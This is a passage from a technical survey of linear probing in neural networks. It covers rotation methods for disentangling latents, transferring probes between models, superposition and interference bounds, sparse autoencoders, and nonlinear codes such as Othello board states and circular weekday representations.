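
- The hidden state is exactly Qz.
- No two latent variables have the same footprint.
- For each pixel, no fixed weighted sum of its nonzero derivatives is zero for practically every input.

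For every R that achieves the minimum, each coordinate of Rh then equals a single latent variable, though the variables' order and signs may change. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. Lighting, for example, can affect every pixel in a scene. The third assumption fails if a pixel is an exactly linear function of two or more latent variables, but in practice a small nonlinear component is enough to recover the variables closely. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear pixel functions, the average correlation between recovered and true variables reached 0.9 once the nonlinear share was about 10%.

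In practice, the method has four steps:

1. Whiten the hidden states, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1.
2. Pick a sample of hidden states and find the nearest neighbours of each.
3. Within each neighbourhood, use ridge regression to predict the pixels from the hidden states. The coefficients form a matrix B that estimates the derivatives there.
4. Search for the R that minimizes the average, over neighbourhoods, of the sum of absolute values in BRᵀ.

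Step 4 uses absolute values instead of counting nonzero entries because the count jumps as R changes, so it has no useful gradient. Step 3 fails unless each neighbourhood has more points than the hidden state has dimensions, and the paper recommends 1.5 times as many points as dimensions.

The table gives results for encoders trained on rendered images with six or eight latent variables. One-to-one recovery pairs each latent variable with a different coordinate and averages the absolute correlations, so a score of 1 is perfect. The few-label probe uses a handful of labels to pick the one coordinate that best tracks a latent variable and fit a straight line to it. Sparse error is the error of a model that can use only a few coordinates.

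| Images | Full-probe R² | One-to-one recovery | Few-label R² | Sparse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured parts of varying intensity | 0.918, unchanged | 0.625 → 0.958 | −0.081 → 0.882 | 2.13 → 1.35 |
| Moving objects | 0.924, unchanged | 0.591 → 0.961 | −0.143 → 0.899 | 2.29 → 1.41 |
| 3D shapes | 0.861, unchanged | 0.640 → 0.921 | not given | not given |

The rotation left the full probe's R² unchanged, as the proof implies, and improved every score that depends on the axes. It raised the few-label probe's score from worse than guessing the average to nearly that of the full probe. This test compares single-coordinate readings with each other, so it doesn't show how a full linear probe would do with the same few labels.

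The scores before the rotation, about 0.6, are higher than the 0.1 in the 100-dimensional example because mixing is milder with only eight coordinates. In a simulation with 2,048 latent variables, DSReg scored 0.82, whereas a random rotation would score about 0.09.

Another set of tests shows why individual variables can be useful even when a full probe already works. The researchers took the true states of three simulated environments, including TwoRoom, and mixed each with a random rotation. They fitted a model of the dynamics to 64 recorded steps, with only two inputs allowed for each predicted coordinate. With DSReg's rotation, the control error fell from 0.81 to 0.58 in TwoRoom, from 1.45 to 1.10 in a block-pushing task and from 1.24 to 0.85 in a task where a robot arm slides a puck. Full linear probes had an R² of 1 in all three environments before and after DSReg's rotation.

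Older methods that choose a rotation from the hidden states alone did not help. On simulated states, one-to-one recovery was 0.65 with no further rotation, 0.62 with principal component analysis, and 0.64 with both Varimax and FastICA, while DSReg reached 0.90. DSReg falls short of 1 because it uses absolute values instead of a count, which sometimes makes a slightly mixed rotation look best.

All of this evidence comes from simulated or rendered data, and nobody has yet tried DSReg on a physical robot. When two latent variables affect exactly the same pixels, DSReg recovers the plane they share but not the variables themselves, because every rotation of the pair affects those pixels too. It also can't linearly recover variables that the encoder didn't encode linearly. On dSprites, a set of simple rendered shapes, a full probe's R² was only about 0.53, and DSReg's one-to-one recovery was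 0.60, barely above the 0.57 of an older sparsity method that used the same derivatives. DSReg is also hard to apply to text, because tokens don't vary smoothly and so have no useful derivatives.

### Reusing a probe on another model

A probe can also fail because it was trained on a different model. Suppose models A and B encode a concept equally well, but h_B = Qh_A. If w is the right weight vector for A, the right one for B is Qw, and reusing w on B gives the score w·Qh_A instead. In the 100-dimensional example with a random Q, this score typically has a correlation of about ±0.1 with the correct one, so accuracy is within a few points of chance. Training a new probe on B would fix this but requires new labels. One can instead run the same unlabelled inputs through both models, fit a linear map M from A's hidden states to B's, and use the weights M⁻ᵀw on B.

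Lee and Kondor prove that such a map exists at the final layer if the two models have identical outputs. Write Λ_A and Λ_B for the matrices that turn the final hidden states into output scores. If the scores agree on every input, then

Λ_B h_B = Λ_A h_A.

If both hidden states have d dimensions and both matrices have rank d, then Λ_B has a left inverse, Λ_B⁺, and

h_B = Λ_B⁺Λ_A h_A.

This matrix works for every input, and it is invertible if A's hidden states span all d dimensions. If the output layer includes constants, a shift may be needed as well. Real models rarely agree exactly, but a second theorem shows that nearly equal scores imply a nearly linear relationship. The error depends on how close the output matrices are to losing rank. The theorems don't cover earlier layers. Lee and Kondor also moved safety monitors, which are probes for unwanted behaviour, from a Qwen model to a Mistral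 model without any labels for the Mistral model.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, creates the same problem between versions of one model. Leask and Al Moubayed address it by describing a probe direction as a weighted sum of hidden states, sometimes as few as ten, without losing performance on the task. They record the example inputs and their weights instead of coordinates, so researchers can run the same inputs through the fine-tuned model and rebuild the direction from the new hidden states.

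The difference of means is already a direction of this kind, with a weight of 1/n₊ on each positive example and −1/n₋ on each negative one. If v is a direction built in this way and the hidden states rotate, the rebuilt direction is Qv, and (Qv)·(Qh) = v·h. For a general invertible map M, the rebuilt direction Mv gives different scores, but the inverse covariance corrects them. Let C be the covariance of the original hidden states, so that MCMᵀ is the new covariance. Then

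(Mv)ᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹(Mh) = vᵀC⁻¹h.

If we centre the hidden states first, shifts have no effect either, so the reading is the same after any invertible affine map.

Leask and Al Moubayed used their probes, which have this invariance, to study why probes trained on a base model often do badly on its fine-tuned version. In some cases, simple transformations of subspaces of the hidden states caused part of the drop in accuracy, and the representation's structure had changed less than other methods suggested. A probe's drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the concept, unless a probe refitted on the fine-tuned model also does badly.

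## What happens when many concepts are active at once?

Having many concepts active at once can harm a full linear probe, although rotating the latent space doesn't. If an encoder stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a probe for one concept also responds to others, and these unwanted responses can add up as more concepts become active. Whether the probe fails depends on how many concepts are active, how many dimensions the encoder has and how rare the concept is.

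### Interference

In a linear representation with strengths zⱼ and representation directions aⱼ, a probe with direction bᵢ reads its own concept's signal, zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ), plus the interference,

Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ).

Only active concepts contribute to this sum, because zⱼ is zero for the rest. Garg and colleagues call interference positive if another concept raises the reading and negative if it lowers it.

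Interference disappears for all m concepts only if the matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ, written BᵀA, is the m-by-m identity matrix. The identity matrix has rank m, but BᵀA has rank at most d, the number of dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable when m is larger than d. Linearly independent directions avoid this problem, so a large number of active concepts matters mainly under superposition.

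Why would a network accept interference at all? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a very small network. It compresses a list of concept values x into a hidden state h = Wx and then tries to restore the list as max(0, Wᵀh + b). In one experiment, the network had to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions:

- When the concepts were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
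- When each concept was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth.
- When each concept was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

If the pentagon's directions have length 1, each concept changes its neighbours' readings by 0.31 and the other two concepts' readings by −0.81. The network can remove much of this interference when only one concept is active. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the negative interference, and adding a negative constant b removes small positive readings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this nonlinear step essential for restoring the list.

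Sparsity makes the tradeoff worthwhile because interference is harmful only when concepts are active together. Two independent concepts that are each active on 50% of inputs are both active on 25% of them, but if each is active on 10%, they overlap on only 1%.

These experiments suggest that density can also hurt a probe in a second way. If storing a concept would cause too much interference, the network may drop it entirely, and then no probe of any kind can read it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three regimes in the same toy model. In the first, the network stores no more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can be perpendicular. In the second, it stores more than that but still drops some, and in the third, it stores them all. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this behaviour carries over to real networks.

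### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example shows how a second active concept can defeat a linear probe. Suppose an encoder stores three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each concept has a strength of zero or more, and at most two are active at once. The label is whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5. Here are four possible inputs:

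| Strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Hidden state | Concept 1 above 0.5? | Reading along a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.87) | yes | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | (0.1, −0.87) | yes | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | 0 |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | no | 0.4 |

The midpoint of the two positive hidden states is (0.1, 0), which lies on the line segment between the two negative ones. The convex hulls of the two classes therefore meet, so no line can separate them. If at most one concept could be active at a time, the probe would work perfectly, because the reading along a₁ would exceed 0.5 exactly when concept 1 was active.

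A nonlinear decoder can still recover every strength. The three directions sum to zero, so the reading

rᵢ = ⅔(aᵢ · h)

equals zᵢ minus the average of the three strengths. At least one strength is zero, so the smallest of the three readings is minus that average. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three therefore gives the exact strengths. For the first input in the table, the readings are about 0.07, 0.47 and −0.53, and subtracting −0.53 gives 0.6, 1 and 0. The decoder is nonlinear because which reading is the smallest depends on the input.

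This decoder has limits too. If all three concepts could be active, the strengths (1, 1, 1) would give the hidden state (0, 0), the same as no concepts. If strengths could be negative, (0, −1, −1) would give the same hidden state as (1, 0, 0). In both cases, no decoder could tell from the hidden state which strengths produced it.

### How many dimensions does every possible input require?

Garg and colleagues prove how many dimensions an encoder needs if it stores m concepts and at most k are active at once. For nonlinear decoders, they use a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. The decoder considers every list of concept values that would produce the observed hidden state, and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With well-chosen directions, this recovers the true list exactly if d is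 at least a constant times

k log(m/k).

Sparsity helps because it leaves few combinations of concepts that could have produced a given hidden state. If two different lists of concept activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same hidden state, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would give a hidden state of zero. That can't happen if every group of 2k concept directions is linearly independent, which is possible even when the number of concepts, m, is far larger than the hidden state's dimension, d.

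A linear probe can't search through candidates, so the encoder must keep interference small for every combination of active concepts. Garg and colleagues show that dimensions proportional to k² log m are enough. In their construction, each concept's probe direction equals its representation direction, all directions have length 1, and no two have a dot product larger than ε/k in absolute value. Up to k active concepts then change a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Random d-dimensional vectors with entries of ±1/√d can meet these conditions. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and the probability that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so with positive probability none exceeds μ once d is at least 4 log(m)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k turns this bound into 4k² log(m)/ε².

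They also prove that no cleverer arrangement can do much better. Every linear scheme needs at least a constant times

(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

dimensions. The proof assumes that d is smaller than this and derives a contradiction:

1. BᵀA has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A theorem by Alon implies that a large matrix of this kind with such a low rank must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal.
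2. The same is true of the part of BᵀA that belongs to any group of m/(4k + 1) concepts. Every such group therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
3. Draw a graph with one point per concept and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, implies that this graph has many lines. Some probe must then receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k other concepts.
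4. At least k of those 2k concepts interfere in the same direction. An input that contains exactly these k shifts the reading by more than ε, so the probe fails on it.

Suppose k = 100 and m = 1,000,000. With natural logarithms and all constants set to one, the nonlinear formula gives about 920 dimensions and the linear lower bound gives 20,000. The true constants are unknown or much larger, so these numbers show only how the formulas grow. The explicit construction above, with a tolerance of ε = 0.5, would need about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per concept, so an encoder of that size would not need superposition.

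Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound grows at the same rate for yes/no concepts, where a probe only has to put each reading on the correct side of a cut-off. The bound still holds if the probe adds a constant and applies an activation function that always increases, because neither changes the order of the readings.

However, the lower bound applies to the m concepts as a group. It implies only that at least one probe fails on at least one input, so an encoder could still keep "dog" free of interference by giving it its own dimension.

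### How many dimensions does a typical input require?

The worst input for a probe contains exactly the concepts that interfere with it most, all shifting its output in the same direction, but such inputs may never occur. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) instead studies one fixed set of active concepts with random representation directions.

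Each probe again uses its concept's own representation direction. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. If s other concepts are active with strengths between −1 and 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference has a variance of at most s/d. Its typical size therefore grows with √s, whereas the worst case grows with s. Vompa proves that

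P(|interference| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−dt²/(2s)).

Adding up this probability over all m concepts gives a sufficient number of dimensions. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This bound grows with k log m rather than k² log m. For k = 100, m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.2 million for the worst-case construction. Reading only one concept requires the bound for that concept alone, which gives about 4,200 dimensions.

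The two results don't conflict, because Garg and colleagues require a single set of directions that works for every combination of active concepts, while Vompa fixes the combination first and allows random directions to fail on it 1% of the time. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 concepts from a million, so even a tiny failure rate leaves an enormous number of combinations on which some probe fails. For example, with random directions in 15,300 dimensions, the 100 concepts that raise a given probe's reading the most would together produce a reading of about 3.2, even when the probe's own concept is absent.

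Real inputs fall between these cases. Related concepts tend to occur together and may have similar directions, so their contributions to a probe's reading may not cancel as random ones do. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which would help a probe detect each of them in ordinary text, but that "Christmas in July" requires the encoder to distinguish them. A probe can therefore do well on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones.

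Vompa checked the formulas in simulations with random directions and k randomly chosen active concepts. It ran 40,000 trials for each combination of 2 to 24 active concepts, 512 to 4,096 stored concepts and 64 to 512 dimensions. A prediction based on the normal distribution closely matched the observed failure rate where failures were rare. This held down to 0.25%, the lowest rate the simulations could measure reliably. The simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, so they support the arithmetic but provide no evidence about trained encoders. Vompa describes the link to language models as speculative.

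### Why rare concepts are harder

A probe can be accurate in Vompa's sense and still be a poor detector. Suppose an encoder has 4,096 dimensions and random representation directions, and 100 concepts are active on every input, each with strength 1. The interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A probe with a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly flags an input without the concept if the interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which happens on about 0.07% of such inputs.

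If the concept occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the probe finds almost every occurrence but also produces about seven false positives for each one, so its precision is only about 13%. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have an accuracy above 99.9% and an AUC that rounds to 1.

The table shows how precision changes with the number of active concepts and the cut-off.

| Active concepts | Standard deviation of interference | Negatives above 0.5 | Precision, cut-off 0.5 | Precision, cut-off 0.7 |
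|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost none | about 100% | about 100% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 13% | 96% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

With 100 active concepts, raising the cut-off to 0.7 almost solves the problem of low precision, and the probe still detects 97% of occurrences. Low precision may therefore only be the result of choosing the cut-off on balanced data. With 400 active concepts, no cut-off works well. Even a cut-off of 1.0, which misses half of all occurrences, gives a precision of only about 7%, although the probe's AUC is still 0.99.

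More labels wouldn't help much here. A trained probe can reduce interference by tilting away from directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. But if a million concepts with random directions are equally likely to be active, the hidden states vary by nearly the same amount in every direction. The best linear probe then points in almost the same direction as the concept's own representation.

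A concept's strength matters as much as the number of other active concepts. If the rare concept had a strength of 2 instead of 1, 400 active concepts would make it about as hard to decode as 100 do in the table. Encoders may well represent some concepts more strongly than others, so two concepts in the same encoder can have very different probe scores.

### Removing interference with a nonlinear decoder

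A nonlinear decoder can do better than a linear probe by estimating which other concepts are active and subtracting their contributions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for finding many concepts at once, but a standard SAE computes each unit's value with a single weighted sum, then sets low values to zero. Interference therefore affects it much as it affects a set of linear probes.

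Vompa's IHT-SAE adds a correction step, named after an older method called iterative hard thresholding. Let D be the SAE's table of representation directions and ẑ its current estimate of the concept values. The decoder starts with a standard SAE's estimate and repeats three operations:

1. It computes the part of the hidden state that the estimate doesn't explain, h − Dẑ.
2. It reads this remainder along every concept's direction and adds a multiple of the result to the estimate, giving ẑ + ηDᵀ(h − Dẑ), where η is a learned step size.
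3. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest, along with any negative values, to zero.

If the first estimate correctly includes a strong concept, subtracting that concept removes most of its interference with the others. The next estimate can then include a weaker concept that the interference had hidden. A related method, MP-SAE, starts with an empty estimate and adds one concept at a time, each time choosing the one that best matches the part of the latent state not yet explained.

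On simulated data with 1,024 concepts in 128 dimensions, this refinement improved the recovery of active concepts. Vompa also tried the methods on an image encoder, CLIP, and a language model, Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 active units per hidden state. The two measures were how much of the hidden states' variance the SAE reconstructed (R²) and how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstructions replaced the original hidden states.

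| Method | CLIP, R² | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen, R² was about 0.999 for every method, too similar to distinguish them, and IHT-SAE with 16 steps had a higher loss than the standard SAE. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large values in the language model's hidden states, which MP-SAE can subtract first. Better reconstruction is consistent with less interference, but these tests used no labelled concepts, so they don't show that the units match concepts people care about.

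### How many concepts are active in real encoders?

Nobody knows how many concepts are active in a real encoder's hidden state, because nobody has the full list of concepts. Researchers usually estimate the number with an SAE, but before training it they choose how many of its units may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that the true number is known only in toy models, and argues that choosing the wrong number makes an SAE learn the wrong directions.

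Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, carried out the most detailed study of this kind on an image encoder. They trained an SAE with 32,000 units on DINOv2's hidden states for 1.4 million photographs. For each image, the encoder produces 261 vectors, mostly for patches, each with 768 dimensions. With only eight active units per vector, the SAE reconstructed more than 88% of the variance.

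That result suggests that a few concepts account for most of each patch vector. But the researchers chose the number eight, and the remaining 12% of the variance could contain many weaker concepts. A probe for the whole image may also face more interference than a probe for one patch, because averaging the vectors combines all their concepts. With eight active units each, 261 vectors could involve up to 2,088 different units.

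Fel and colleagues also found several departures from a simple picture of sparse concepts with nearly perpendicular directions:

- Three units were active on a very large share of vectors, though only weakly. They tracked position in the image.
- Most pairs of directions were close to perpendicular, but some formed small, tight clusters, and the directions were more similar overall than random ones.
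- The directions were concentrated in some parts of the 768-dimensional space and sparse in others.
- Some units came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which seemed to represent the two ends of a single scale.

The paper describes the representations as "partially dense". The similar directions probably matter more for a probe than the three dense units do. Vompa's formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all dimensions, so it will underestimate interference between concepts in the same cluster. Fel and colleagues tested which units mattered most for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The directions of the top 100 units for each task were more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen units. Interference may therefore be strongest between the concepts that a researcher most wants to distinguish, such as the boundaries of different kinds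 of object.

However, part of this similarity could come from the method. Every direction in the SAE had to be a weighted average of real hidden states, a constraint meant to make the results more stable. If the hidden states share a component, directions built from them will share it too, but the random directions used for comparison will not.

Because of these departures, Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 may store concepts as landmark points rather than as directions of unlimited length. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the outputs of several heads are then summed. A patch vector could therefore be a sum of several averages, each taken over a set of landmarks. One set might contain kinds of animal, another colours and another textures, so that a patch of a rabbit combines points near "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy".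 Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the mathematical term for adding regions in this way.

Fel and colleagues present this account as a working hypothesis, and some evidence supports it. About ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patch vectors at least as well as the SAE did. But the landmarks were chosen separately for each image, while the SAE had to use the same directions for all images, so the comparison doesn't settle which account is right.

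Evidence from text models fits the sparse picture somewhat better. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reasoned that if hidden states are sparse sums of fixed directions, a small SAE should find the most common concepts, and larger SAEs should find the same ones plus rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a close match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 units. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which doesn't look for sparse sums, most comparisons showed no shared directions and none showed more than 15%.

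These SAEs had 32 to 128 active units per text. If 128 equally strong concepts had random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the interference would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, a little more than in the rare-concept example. The researchers again chose the number of active units, and this choice affected the results. As the SAEs grew, some broad concepts, such as "starts with the letter a", became harder to find and then easier again. This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest ones.

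Language models also have some directions that are active much of the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the two densest units in SAEs for GPT-2 small were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in a text, and the other was active on about 35% and was more active earlier. Dense units often came in opposite pairs there too, which the paper conjectures was a symptom of poor optimization.

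Sun and Stolfo tested whether dense units come from the training of the SAE or from the language model itself. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense units from the hidden states, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other units, the new SAE still learned the dense ones. The dense signals therefore seem to come from the language model's hidden states. Some of them track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token.

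A few dense directions shouldn't hurt a full linear probe much. As long as the concept's own direction isn't a combination of them, the probe can stay perpendicular to all of them, losing one dimension for each. The interference it can't cancel this way comes from thousands of concepts that are each active only occasionally.

One type of dense unit could cause a different problem. Sun and Stolfo found opposite pairs of units in the middle layers that seemed to track whichever topics were current in a text. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's hidden states along such a direction and had another language model judge which topic the resulting text matched. The judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in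 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. If these directions change meaning between texts, a probe with fixed weights can't use them to recognize a topic across texts, even without interference.

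## Which concepts do trained networks store in a nonlinear form?

Some concepts have no single direction for a linear probe to read, whereas interference only makes an existing direction hard to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines this case for concepts in superposition as one where some decoder recovers the concept with an R² of at least 1 − ε but no linear decoder does. The best-documented candidates in trained networks are the colours of discs on a game board, the days of the week and the items in a memorized list. Linear probes had failed on the disc colours mainly because of the labels.

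### Othello: colour or ownership?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games to predict the next legal move. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not the board. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

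The researchers then probed the model's hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for the best one on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7% on the trained model, but only to 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. To check that the model used this encoding, they adjusted the hidden states until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

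In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with the ownership labels described earlier (the player about to move or the opponent). The table shows the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

| Probe | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
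| Neural network, colour | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, ownership | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

To see why the labels matter, suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for a disc's owner (1 for the player about to move, −1 for the opponent) and one for whose turn it is (1 for black, −1 for white).

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Hidden state (owner, turn) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | (1, 1) | Black |
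| Black | Opponent | (−1, 1) | White |
| White | Player to move | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Opponent | (−1, −1) | Black |

The first coordinate alone gives the owner. Colour is the product of the two coordinates, which is the exclusive-or problem again, so no weighted sum can compute it. The nonlinear probe is a neural network, which can compute this product, so it could work out colours from two concepts the model had stored linearly.

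This also explains why the linear colour probes scored about 75%. Around 53% of squares are empty, and emptiness doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the rest would be right on about 76% of squares.

Ownership is a natural concept for the model because the rules are the same for both players once "black" and "white" become "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. They also tested the ownership directions by adding them to the hidden states to flip a disc. The average number of errors in the predicted moves, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which relied on the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

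Other Othello models also have linear board codes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found them in models much smaller than this one, although a one-layer model did not use its code to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar board features.

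### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder units with similar directions and examined the part of the hidden state that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

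If Monday is day 0, day k lies at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) on an ideal circle. The last column of the table gives the best linear prediction of the day's number from both coordinates.

| Day | Position | Number | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 3 | 3.0 |
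| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 4 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 5 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 6 | 4.0 |

A linear fit to the day's position in the week has an R² of only 0.66 and puts Monday after Wednesday. Any weighted sum of the coordinates rises along one half of the circle of days and falls along the other, so it can't increase steadily from Monday to Sunday. Two weighted sums are enough to identify the day. Engels and colleagues trained a "circular probe" whose two linear outputs predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which together determine the day.

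A circle is less of a problem for yes/no probes. Each day is a corner of a seven-sided polygon, so a straight line can separate it from the other six. A line can also separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not a set like Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Engels and colleagues call the code linear in that it occupies a plane, and nonlinear only in that the plane has more than one dimension.

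A plane could still represent two unrelated one-dimensional concepts. To rule this out, researchers looked for a rotation that would make the two coordinates independent or put many of the points close to zero on one coordinate. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 units, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for resistance to both kinds of split.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the hidden state for the named day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about the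 other day. When they tried points throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circular code without being able to calculate with it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, because those changed the month going into the calculation. The model also stores the sum in circular codes, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The position on the period-10 circle gives the sum's last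 digit, which no single weighted sum of the circle's coordinates can give.

Researchers disagree about whether the points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous code for time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that Llama-3.1-8B has seven separate states instead. Clock times moved the hidden state at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equal push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

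This makes the circle less of an obstacle to probing. If nothing meaningful lies between the days, seven yes/no probes capture the information in the circle, and a separate linear probe might read the hour. Ordinary text makes probing harder because the words before a weekday shift all seven points together. In Gupta and colleagues' sample of web text, hidden states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Subtracting the shift common to all seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23. A probe limited to the circle's plane would therefore confuse neighbouring days more often than one that could estimate the shift from other coordinates.

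### Curves for counts and other quantities

Other ordered quantities lie along open curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks a line's length to decide where to break it. The character counts lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions. The paper describes this shape as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable.

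Whether a code is linear can depend on whether the probe estimates a count or detects one particular value. If the counts lie on a straight line, a linear regression can recover them exactly, but no linear yes/no probe can single out 40, because it lies between 39 and 41. If they lie on a suitable curve, a flat boundary can separate each count from the others, as it can for days arranged on a circle, but a linear regression may be less accurate.

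Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, fitted linear probes for several ordinal quantities in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. The probes identified table columns with at least 98% accuracy and code indentation with about 94%. For bracket nesting depth, accuracy was only 53% to 57%, compared with at least 99% in training and 9% by chance. A curved code probably doesn't explain the low score, because column numbers had much the same geometry, with over 90% of the variance between average hidden states along one direction, and the probes decoded them almost perfectly. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the bracket probes memorized links between particular bracket characters and depths.

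### Codes that use size instead of direction

A network can also store several items along the same directions at different scales. Suppose it must remember two symbols, x₁ and x₂, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, in a single number:

h = x₁ + 0.1x₂.

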